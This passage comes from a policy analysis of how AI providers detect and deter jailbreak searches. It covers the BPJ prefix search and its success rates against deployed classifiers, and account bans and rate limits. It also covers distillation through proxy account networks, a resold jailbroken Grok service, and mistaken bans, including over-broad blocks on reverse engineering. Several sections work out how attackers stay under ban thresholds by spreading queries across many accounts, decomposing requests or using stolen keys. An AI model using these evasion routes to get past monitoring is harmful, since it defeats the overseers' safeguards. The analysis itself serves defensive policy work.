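### What a finished search is worth

A single search can produce more than one usable jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran BPJ against its own deployed classifiers and got 135 prefixes from one run. If accounts cost $33,000, that is about $244 per prefix. An attacker could share the prefixes or keep some in reserve.

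Randomly chosen prefixes got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest deployed classifier, depending on whether the prompts were sent to Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. The sample is small, but most of the other jailbreaks tested did far worse.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each jailbreak reduced the model's accuracy on science questions. BPJ reduced it by less than 5% on the three protected models. Some complicated ciphers got past the classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's performance by about a third. That difference could make an expensive search worthwhile for someone who needs accurate answers.

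Using the finished jailbreak sets off few flags. Anthropic expects the people it worries about most to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If 8% of 60 queries triggered flags, the attacker would collect about five, well below a threshold of 100. Banning the accounts used for the search is too late once it has succeeded, so the provider has to detect use of the jailbreak by other means. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers after the conversation to look for jailbreaks that the real-time ones miss.

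### Making the search itself longer

A provider can also make a search more expensive by changing the classifier so that the search needs more queries. The number of bans rises in proportion, so a stronger classifier that doubles *N* also doubles the bans.

Anthropic reproduced BPJ and shared three preliminary findings, which Davies and colleagues report without numbers. Probes may resist this kind of attack better than classifiers that read only text, possibly because effective prefixes are harder to find. Training a classifier on successful BPJ prefixes may help it recognise new ones. Randomly choosing between two similar classifiers for each query may also help, even if BPJ can defeat each one separately.

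When the classifier is chosen at random, an attacker whose changed prefix gets through can't tell whether the change worked or a different classifier judged it. They can repeat queries to find out, but each repetition takes time and may add a flag. Davies and colleagues did not test BPJ on classifiers with a large random element, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Both companies have since built defences specifically against BPJ, according to UK AISI. The system cards for new models give some indication of how safeguards have changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. Anthropic expected this system to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

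Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about five days trying to apply BPJ to these safeguards. It found no universal jailbreak, although it had some success with single replies and made limited progress on longer tasks. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a lasting improvement, since an industry researcher had needed several weeks just to reproduce BPJ. Trajectory Labs also did most of its testing on a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not on Fable 5 itself.

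The public bounty for the same safeguards received about 100,000 attempts, from around 1,000 hours of work, and produced no universal jailbreak. Participants had no access to the programming interface (API), so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. The result is therefore better evidence of how the safeguards hold up against people working by hand than against searches like BPJ.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, meaning one that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks and gives an attacker substantial new abilities. The robustness tests in both cards count hours, attempts and completed tasks, but not how many accounts an attacker would have lost, so they do little to replace the guesses in the ban calculation with measurements.

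OpenAI (2026) also described its safeguards for GPT-5.5 as its strongest to date, but the UK institute found a universal jailbreak within six hours of testing, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank commentary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the safeguards for GPT-5.6 its "most robust yet". The AI Security Leaderboard did not find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better evidence of an improvement than OpenAI's own description.

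### Searches too small to limit

At a moderate rate limit of 60 queries a minute, one account could send 21,600 queries in six hours, about 3% of BPJ's 660,000. The testers may have used more accounts or had higher limits, but skilled people can also replace many queries with good guesses.

The next table covers searches of different sizes under the earlier assumptions that half the queries trigger flags and that the provider bans an account as soon as it reaches 100 flags. The times are for an attacker who uses one account at a time and replaces it immediately after each ban.

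| Search | Queries | Time at 10 a minute | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, one request | 90 at most | 9 minutes | 0 |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, one run | 400 at most | 40 minutes | 2 |
| Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1 | about 6,500 | 11 hours | 32 |
| Best-of-N, one request | 10,000 at most | 17 hours | 50 |
| BPJ against a simple classifier | 25,000–30,000 | 42–50 hours | 125–150 |
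| BPJ against Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | 46 days | 3,300 |

PAIR could not reach the ban threshold even if every query were flagged. A provider could stop it only by banning accounts after a few dozen flags or fewer. A rate limit wouldn't help either. At $10 per account, an attacker could replace the two accounts lost in a 400-query run for $20.

However, small searches don't achieve the same results as large ones. The simple classifier in the table was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model instructed to answer only "block" or "allow". BPJ needed more than 20 times as many queries to defeat the deployed systems as it did to defeat this classifier. Trying random prefixes, as in Best-of-N, failed even against the simple classifier. Strong classifiers make automated searches use so many queries that rate limits and bans can make a difference.

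An attacker's success with a small number of queries can vary widely between target models. Anthropic's automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the target model and can return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. It completed 73% of a set of cyber tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, but only 5% on Fable 5. In a later version of the test, Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5.

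People with the right experience can still get results quickly. The UK institute developed a jailbreak for single replies from Fable 5 within a few hours. In about two more days, it extended the jailbreak to tasks with several steps, although the jailbreak didn't work reliably on complete long tasks. An attacker can also shorten an automated search by starting from a partial success. Anthropic reported that, before BPJ, government testers had built a system that turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one.

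Decomposition attacks can also work without many queries or flags. Trajectory Labs sent its 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 over roughly 74 hours, or about 1.5 a minute. Ten of the sessions it reported as possible breaks used decomposition, with permitted requests such as explaining a type of vulnerability or writing a small general-purpose program. Four of the ten led to a working attack, each time with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. When the testers stated the real objective, the safeguards blocked the request.

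## How do providers enforce limits on people with many accounts?

A ban does little to stop an attacker who can open a new account that works just as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore give new accounts less capacity and look for linked accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic also verify customers' identities for a few sensitive uses. The companies' help pages describe these measures in some detail, but leave out most of the numbers an outsider would need to judge them.

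### Rate limits by tier

OpenAI sets rate limits for each organisation and for each project within it, and Google sets them for each project. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits for each organisation. Creating more API keys within the same organisation or project therefore doesn't raise the limit, although a second organisation would presumably get its own limits.

Customers get higher limits as they spend more or build up a history. OpenAI raises limits automatically as an organisation buys more credit. Google's second paid tier requires $100 in payments and three days since the first payment, and its third requires $1,000 and 30 days. Anthropic may start new organisations on an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict how quickly an organisation's traffic can grow.

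Standard rate limits are high because companies need to run products on these models. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, an organisation can send 1,000 requests a minute to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4,000 to Claude Fable 5.2. The BPJ search against Sonnet 4.5 used 660,000 queries, which would take 11 hours at 1,000 a minute unless separate token caps slowed it down. Its $330 cost would also fit under the tier's $500 monthly spending cap. Rate limits on established accounts are therefore a weak defence against even the largest known searches. The lower limits on new accounts could matter more, but Anthropic's public page doesn't list them.

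### From a warning to a ban

OpenAI has published the clearest sequence of penalties. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It may also delay replies to a suspicious user while it runs more checks.

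In seven days, an account sending 80 queries a minute could make the 800,000 queries that the BPJ search against GPT-5 used. OpenAI says it may also block accounts for suspicious activity, so it may act much sooner, but it doesn't publish how quickly it usually does so.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar process for the models OpenAI considers most capable of hacking. OpenAI temporarily withdraws access when suspicious activity passes "defined thresholds", but it doesn't give the numbers.

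Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, signing up from an unsupported location, and breaking its terms of service. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, so splitting queries among several keys wouldn't hide them. It can also put an entire organisation on hold for unusual activity.

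Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes four possible steps for Gemini API customers: an email, temporary usage limits, a temporary suspension and, as a last resort, permanent closure. Google keeps prompts and replies for 55 days to look for violations, compared with 30 days for Claude Fable 5.

None of the three companies appears to publish how many flags lead to a warning or a ban, or what share of abusive accounts it catches. Publishing the thresholds would help attackers stay below them. Publishing a detection rate would reveal less, but the rate is hard to calculate because a provider doesn't know how many abusers it missed.

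Anthropic reported 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), more than 16 times the 690,000 it reported for the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). The increase could mean better detection, more users or more fake accounts. Anthropic may also be counting more kinds of ban, since the 2025 page mentioned only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 page also mentions terms of service and unsupported regions. Neither total shows how many people ran the accounts.

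The companies also say little about whether they compare queries with one another. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching among the company's tools, but doesn't explain what the hash matching covers. Google Cloud comes closest to describing a query store. Google may turn logged prompts and replies into "anonymized shingles" and analyse usage patterns for one model, a version of Gemini 4 with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. Shingles are usually short, overlapping pieces of text used to find near-copies, like the windows that Blacklight hashes. Google keeps these logs inside each customer's own environment, and it is unclear whether it compares shingles across customers. These descriptions don't establish whether any of the three companies runs a stateful detector like those in the research papers.

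### Apps with many users

Many people use a model through another company's app, so the model's provider sees only that company's account. Banning the account would cut off everyone who uses the app, but leaving it active would let an abuser continue.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stays the same for each user. Developers create it by hashing a username or email address so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original. OpenAI can then block one person instead of the whole organisation. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes how apps that use Vercel's service to reach several models can pass such identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

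The identifiers are optional, but without them OpenAI may suspend a developer's whole organisation for one user's behaviour. OpenAI also relies on the developer to stop a blocked user from opening a new account in the app. This works only if the developer is honest, since someone running a service for criminals could make up a new identifier for every request.

### A network of 20,000 accounts

The best-documented test of enforcement against many accounts involves copying a model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and it also used them to argue for controls on chip exports.

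Accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which wouldn't look unusual for a business customer. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying queries with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

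Anthropic linked the accounts mainly through account and traffic data rather than the wording of individual prompts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns. Anthropic used IP addresses and request metadata to help identify the companies responsible, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity on their own platforms. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, so the prompts were informative only in bulk. Anthropic saw variations of such requests arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

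This is an example of batch-level monitoring, and it shows that a provider can connect accounts that look ordinary on their own. It is much weaker evidence that a provider can do so quickly. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, but the campaign reached more than 13 million exchanges. It also lasted long enough for MiniMax to switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic doesn't report how many exchanges each campaign had made before Anthropic detected it, and it can't count the campaigns it didn't detect.

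Anthropic says it has since built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to recognise copying, and tools that look for coordination across many accounts. It has tightened checks on its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, which people had often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training another model without making them worse for customers. It has not published measurements of how well any of this works.

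The proxy networks also spread their accounts across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single platform handled all the traffic. Google Cloud now requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 through its service to share prompts and replies with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. That gives Anthropic a better chance of matching accounts on Google's platform with accounts on its own.

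### Why a jailbreak search would look different

Someone copying a model wants many good answers, while someone searching for a jailbreak wants one prompt that works, so they leave different traces.

| | Copying a model | Searching for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Typical query | An ordinary task, such as writing code | A harmful request, altered again and again |
| Number of queries | 150,000 to 13 million in Anthropic's three cases | From at most 90 for PAIR to 800,000 for BPJ |
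| Flags from safety classifiers | Probably few | Often many |
| Result of a late ban | The attacker keeps the answers collected so far | The attacker keeps a working jailbreak |

Anthropic's experience is most useful here for linking accounts. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing could expose a large jailbreak search as well as a copying campaign. Counting each account's flags separately might miss the search, because 660,000 queries spread over 20,000 accounts average only 33 each, too few to reach a ban threshold of 100 flags even if every query were flagged.

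A provider could keep a shared store of only flagged queries instead of recording every query. A jailbreak search triggers many flags and classifiers flag very little ordinary traffic, so the store would be far smaller and a coordinated search would be easier to pick out. None of the companies has said that it does this.

Time is the bigger problem, because the provider has to stop a jailbreak search before it succeeds, whereas a copying campaign stopped halfway still leaves the copier with less.

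### Buying access from someone else

Resale lets people use a jailbroken model without an account with its provider. In August 2026 ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* described Kriminal, a website that advertises an AI with "no guardrails" for $12.99 to $99 a month. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) identifies ThreatDown as the business security arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes.

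ThreatDown found the names of Kriminal's suppliers in the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser, although Kriminal claimed to have its own model. The code listed xAI's Grok as the main model for all chats and the service OpenRouter as the source of others. When ThreatDown asked, the service also identified itself as Grok, though ThreatDown notes that operators can make such a service give any answer. The code listed Claude as an option for long documents, but didn't show how Kriminal got access to it. Kriminal adds the same jailbreak text to every request.

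Kriminal's requests reach a model's provider under the operator's account, so the provider has no direct way of knowing who typed them. Customers pay Kriminal in cryptocurrency without proving their identity. The payment company can't see what they bought, and the company that carries the web traffic can't see what the traffic is for. Each supplier can act on only its own part of the business. If a provider bans the operator, the customers lose access but remain unknown, and they can buy from another seller.

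Reselling also lets one person find a jailbreak and sell it to thousands who never search for one themselves. A detector that looks for searches would find nothing in those customers' queries. Kriminal's homepage claimed 18,400 messages from 2,300 active users. If those figures are right, the average user had sent eight messages, which would be too few for most detectors that look for patterns over time.

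If every request from the operator's account contains the same jailbreak text, a provider that discovers the text can search for it in other accounts. Banning the operator's account also interrupts service for every customer at once, at least until the operator finds a replacement.

The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes an earlier product like Kriminal, also built on Grok, that someone advertised on a criminal forum in February 2025. Other services sell cheap access to ordinary models. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports on one that exploits cloud companies' free credits. Customers who use it to hide from Anthropic have to trust its criminal operator, who can read every prompt.

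Attackers can also hide their identity by using stolen accounts. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and released in August 2026. The data contained thousands of working login tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys. Queries sent with a stolen key appear to come from a real customer and benefit from that customer's history and higher rate limits. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an attacker used a stolen AI key for about three weeks while breaking into other organisations. Checking customers when they sign up can't prevent this. The provider or the key's owner has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed.

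### Sharing information between companies

Each company sees only part of an operation, so a tip from another can reveal what its own monitoring missed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian scam network that used ChatGPT. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of copying campaigns with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities.

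Shared information can also help when attackers move between models or return after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers seldom stay on one platform and may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption.

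The companies refer only to "technical indicators" and "threat signals", so it is unclear whether they share jailbreak prompts as well as information about accounts. The examples also come from investigations of scams, influence campaigns and copying, activities that lasted long enough for staff to study them. A tip that arrives after a few days could help a provider find people using a jailbreak, but it would probably come too late to stop a short search for one.

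### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks make accounts harder to replace, because it is harder to open 20,000 accounts if each one requires a different passport rather than just an email address.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing identity checks for "a few use cases". Customers must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. The company Persona collects and keeps the images, which Anthropic can view when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train on them. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users still worried about how the companies would store and use their data.

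OpenAI and Anthropic make more use of identity checks in their trusted-access programmes, which loosen some safeguards for approved customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three levels of access for security work:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attempts to break into systems. Only organisations can apply, and they can give access to at most 75 people.
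- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applications with the US government and allows at most 25 people per organisation.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two main levels. Individuals can apply only for the lower one, and they must verify their identity and log in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID.

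Both programmes have rules against sharing and stealing access, which would defeat identity verification. OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling access or sharing it with outside users. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let outside customers send their own prompts to the less restricted models. It requires applicants for Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys at that level. The attacker who used a stolen key for three weeks would have lost access within seven days under such a rule.

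### Requiring verified identity for dangerous subjects

These programmes are mostly for people who want fewer refusals. A provider could go further and require verified identity from anyone who wants detailed help in a dangerous field such as virology. Such a scheme might work as follows:

1. The provider removes detailed virology from its general model's training data and offers a separate model that knows the subject.
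2. Customers show a passport or similar ID to use the separate model, and they pay several times the normal price, which covers the cost of closer monitoring.
3. Several different monitoring models check every query and reply, and trained staff read the most suspicious ones.
4. The provider permanently bans anyone who tries to jailbreak the model and reports suspected weapons work to the police.

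The advantage is that the monitors don't have to be very reliable. Suppose staff read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and a query that really seeks help with a weapon has only a 5% chance of being among them. If someone needs 100 such queries, the chance that staff see at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Verifying users' identities gives detection more serious consequences, even if it doesn't improve the detector. A person might accept the odds of being detected if they can open another account, but one who has shown a passport risks prosecution and can't easily try again.

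The calculation optimistically assumes that each query has an independent chance of detection. A jailbreak that gets past the monitors once will probably get past them again, which is why the scheme uses several different monitors. Someone who needed only ten queries would have about a 40% chance of being caught. If 200 people each sent 100 queries, there would be roughly a 70% chance that at least one of them went undetected. The provider would therefore need to tighten its monitoring or close the service if attempts became common.

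An attacker could also search for a jailbreak on a model that doesn't require identification, and use the verified account only to submit the finished one. Stolen accounts and false documents would remain a risk.

The scheme would be harder to apply to hacking, because ordinary programming relies on many of the same skills. A provider can't easily remove those skills from its general model, so it would have to ask a much larger share of its customers for ID. But a criminal group that wants to hack many targets needs far more queries than someone seeking advice on one weapon, so even a weak monitor has more chances to detect it.

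Customers would give up some privacy under any such scheme, because staff would read some of their prompts and a record would connect their names to questions about dangerous subjects. A journalist or a researcher at a company with secrets to protect might reasonably decide not to ask. Reviewing prompts could also take a lot of staff time, since 0.1% of a million daily queries is 1,000 a day.

Some legitimate users would lose access. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs or photocopies, for example, and its Red Team level excludes even skilled independent researchers. Students and small laboratories could struggle to prove that their work is legitimate. They might also choose a competitor that asks fewer questions and is less likely to ban them by mistake. This gives each company a commercial reason to keep its checks light unless its rivals also adopt stricter ones.

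## Who gets banned by mistake?

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, ten of which belong to people running jailbreak searches. Its detector catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users. It flags about 10 attackers and 1,000 innocent users, so only about 1% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × α)

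where *b* is the share of accounts that belong to attackers (the base rate), *d* is the share of attackers caught and α is the false positive rate. Catching every attacker would barely change the result in this example. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.001% would leave about ten innocent users among the flags, and half of the flags would then be right. The original detector would do equally well if there were 1,000 attackers instead of ten. A provider doesn't know how many attackers it has, so it can learn how often its flags are right only by investigating a sample of them.

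False flags also accumulate with repeated checks. If the detector checked every account weekly and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of innocent users within a year. In practice it would probably flag fewer people but flag them repeatedly, because the same jobs and habits would keep triggering it. Providers also run more than one detector. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers running at once, each for a different kind of harm. Ten detectors with a false positive rate of 0.1% each could flag up to 10,000 of every million innocent users.

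### Checking before banning

A second check can remove most of these errors if it uses different evidence from the first. In the table, the second check is assumed to confirm 90% of the attackers flagged by the first.

| Process | Attackers banned | Innocent users banned | Share of bans that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at the first flag | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Second check clears 90% of innocent users | 9 | 100 | 8% |
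| Second check clears 99% of innocent users | 9 | 10 | 47% |

A human reviewer can look at the account's history and ask what the customer was doing. Running the same prompts through a similar classifier would probably clear far fewer people, because the second classifier would tend to make the same mistakes as the first. At ten minutes per case, human review of all 1,010 flagged accounts would take about 170 hours.

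The provider can slow down a flagged account while it waits for that review. Lowering the limit from 60 queries a minute to one would cut the number an attacker could send during a one-day review from 86,400 to 1,440. Someone typing by hand would hardly notice the lower limit, but it could stop a company's product from working. It also wouldn't stop PAIR, which could send its 90 queries in an hour and a half.

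Similarly, OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* covering 2024 says that an automated system tracked each account's violations and sent warnings, while manual review typically identified the violations that could lead to a ban. A help page for individual users says that OpenAI usually responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked reply, and bans people only for "egregious behavior".

Providers also apply milder measures by mistake, but these do less damage. OpenAI has acknowledged that its abuse and fraud systems wrongly limited some customers' usage of Codex, its coding agent.

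### Honest users who look like searchers

Software developers often run the same set of prompts after every change to a product. If they are testing whether the product refuses harmful requests, those prompts will be harmful. Khilar found that a monitor comparing accounts can mistake an innocent benchmark run for an attack.

Users who rephrase a refused request are hard to distinguish from attackers running a small search. Models sometimes refuse harmless questions, which gives an honest user a good reason to try again. One mistaken refusal can therefore produce a series of similar flagged prompts, and a detector may treat the series as stronger evidence of an attack than the first prompt alone.

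Security researchers ask for many of the same things as attackers because they need to understand how an attack works. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards that let the model write proofs of concept, small programs that demonstrate a security flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw a copy of the findings and said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. The wording of such a request may not show whether its author wants to fix the flaw or exploit it.

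### The reverse-engineering bans

In October and November 2026, OpenAI customers complained that they had lost their accounts for reverse engineering, which means taking software or a device apart to learn how it works. In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, written for the news site 404 Media, Koebler (2026) reported that people were using AI to revive abandoned gadgets and remove advertising from their televisions. Some Codex users then received warnings, restrictions or bans. Several Claude users found that safety checks stopped them from doing the same work, but the reported bans were all from OpenAI.

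OpenAI banned a researcher who posts as log4j and had been examining Samsung televisions. On 23 October, it gave "cyber abuse" as the reason. The researcher said the account held about $500 in credit. The account was working again by 3 November. That day, log4j shared an email in which OpenAI apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report.

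Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, had already responded publicly on 26 October. He wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. Complaints continued. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, from the site VPNLab, describes a developer who received a warning on 2 November after asking Codex to review the security of their own code. OpenAI had not said how many accounts were affected.

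Gogineni's explanation suggests that the problem was in judging what the requests were about, and nothing in these reports shows that OpenAI was comparing queries with one another. The cases are still useful evidence about bans, because a detector that counts a classifier's flags also counts the mistaken ones. If the classifier wrongly flags decompilation (turning a finished program back into readable code), someone who spends a week decompiling a television's software can collect enough flags to reach almost any threshold for a ban.

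These mistakes also push legitimate users to models the provider can't monitor. Matt Brown, a security researcher quoted in the same VPNLab article, was buying hardware to run open models himself because the large companies' rules could change without warning.

### What appeals reveal

Anthropic's published figures give a rough idea of how often bans are wrong. The first row comes from its report for the second half of 2025 and the second from its latest figures.

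| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them.

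The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of the total for early 2026, but that probably understates the error rate because some innocent people never appeal. Assuming the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones gives about 1.2 million mistakes, which is probably much too high because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The totals also cover every kind of ban, so they don't show how often Anthropic mistakes an honest user for a jailbreaker.

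For comparison, the European Commission says online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act. Most of those decisions concerned very different services, and removing a post is less serious than closing an account. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and possible error but gives no error rate for bans.

The appeal procedures are simple. OpenAI sends banned users a link to an appeal form and asks for details of how they used the account. OpenAI said in its 2024 report that a person reviewed each appeal. It aims to finish most reviews in the UK within ten business days. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal and usually to export their data. It warns that replies are currently slower than normal.

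Some customers describe a worse experience. In the OpenAI forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, one person said that an appeal against a "cyber abuse" ban failed within ten minutes, apparently without human review. In *Account Deactivated*, another customer said that OpenAI admitted a mistake and promised to restore the account but never did. These complaints are unverified, and people whose appeals went smoothly have less reason to post.

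Effective enforcement also makes a wrongful ban harder to escape. After a serious violation, OpenAI may ban a person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. This hinders attackers, but it leaves an innocent customer dependent on an appeal. A detailed explanation of the ban would help that customer contest it, but an attacker could use the same explanation to work out what to change.

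### Should approved testers be exempt?

Safety researchers are an awkward case because they really are searching for jailbreaks. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. Two of the paper's authors, Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey, had helped create PAIR. The paper argues that the threat of suspension discourages honest testers but not malicious users, and steers research towards models such as Meta's Llama, which people can run without an account.

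Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who follow agreed rules on reporting flaws and avoiding harm:

- A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, for example under US laws against hacking. It would not protect them from criminal charges.
- A technical safe harbour is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to restore any account suspended by mistake.

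The provider has to tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the API keys they hand out. Alternatively, the provider could suspend accounts as usual and offer an independent appeal. They also object to companies alone deciding who is acting in good faith.

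More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour in March 2024, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later supported the idea. OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protections.

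HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has since published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to waive some of their terms of service and not to take legal action. HackerOne's announcement doesn't name any AI company that has adopted it, and the listed commitments don't include keeping researchers' accounts open.

Access in 2026 still depends mostly on the companies' approval. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic let accepted testers look for weapons-related jailbreaks under confidentiality agreements. Anthropic also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks from anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that existing safe harbours may not clearly cover jailbreaks. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to place independent evaluators inside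 their companies, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that evaluation on a company's own terms is vulnerable to capture by the industry.

The best argument for exemptions is what testers have found with them. BPJ, for example, came from tests on exempt accounts and led both companies to build new defences. Exemptions would do less to reduce false alarms overall. If approved testers accounted for 300 of the 1,000 false flags in the opening example, exempting them would raise the share of flags that are correct from 1% to only 1.4%.

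Someone could steal or misuse an exempt account. This would save an attacker the cost of replacing banned accounts, which was about $33,000 for a BPJ search against Claude in the earlier calculation. A provider can reduce this risk by limiting each exemption to certain subjects, dates and numbers of queries, and by continuing to monitor the account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly suggests that evaluators' legal protection should depend on staying within the agreed scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safe harbours that prevent suspensions as well as lawsuits, but don't give blanket immunity.

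An exemption also prevents testers from measuring how many accounts an attacker would lose to bans. To measure this, they would need ordinary accounts that the provider bans as usual and restores after the test. Promising to restore accounts is safer than exempting them, because anyone who stole one would still face the normal defences.

### The privacy cost of remembering prompts

A detector that tracks queries over time must also keep some record of innocent people's prompts. In the opening example, 999,990 of the million accounts in the store belong to people who have done nothing wrong. If traffic is steady, keeping prompts for 90 days instead of 30 triples the amount that a hacker could steal or a government could demand. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for users' content in the first half of 2026, and 620 for other data. Providers also don't fully control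 when they delete data. OpenAI's *Can you reactivate my deleted account?* says that legal developments may affect how long the company keeps some data.

Longer storage adds little against a search as large as BPJ's. It would help more against someone who uses a finished jailbreak a few times a week for months.

A provider could keep only flagged prompts for longer. This would spare nearly all ordinary traffic, but it would miss many decomposition attacks. The flagged prompts of innocent people may also be unusually sensitive, such as questions about self-harm.

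Storing hashes instead of text would reveal less about customers but could miss reworded prompts. Embeddings match reworded prompts better, but they can also reveal what a customer asked about. Neither is much use in an appeal, because the reviewer needs to read the original conversation to see whether the customer was attacking the model or had a harmless reason for sending similar queries, such as repairing a television.

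## Does patching published jailbreaks help?

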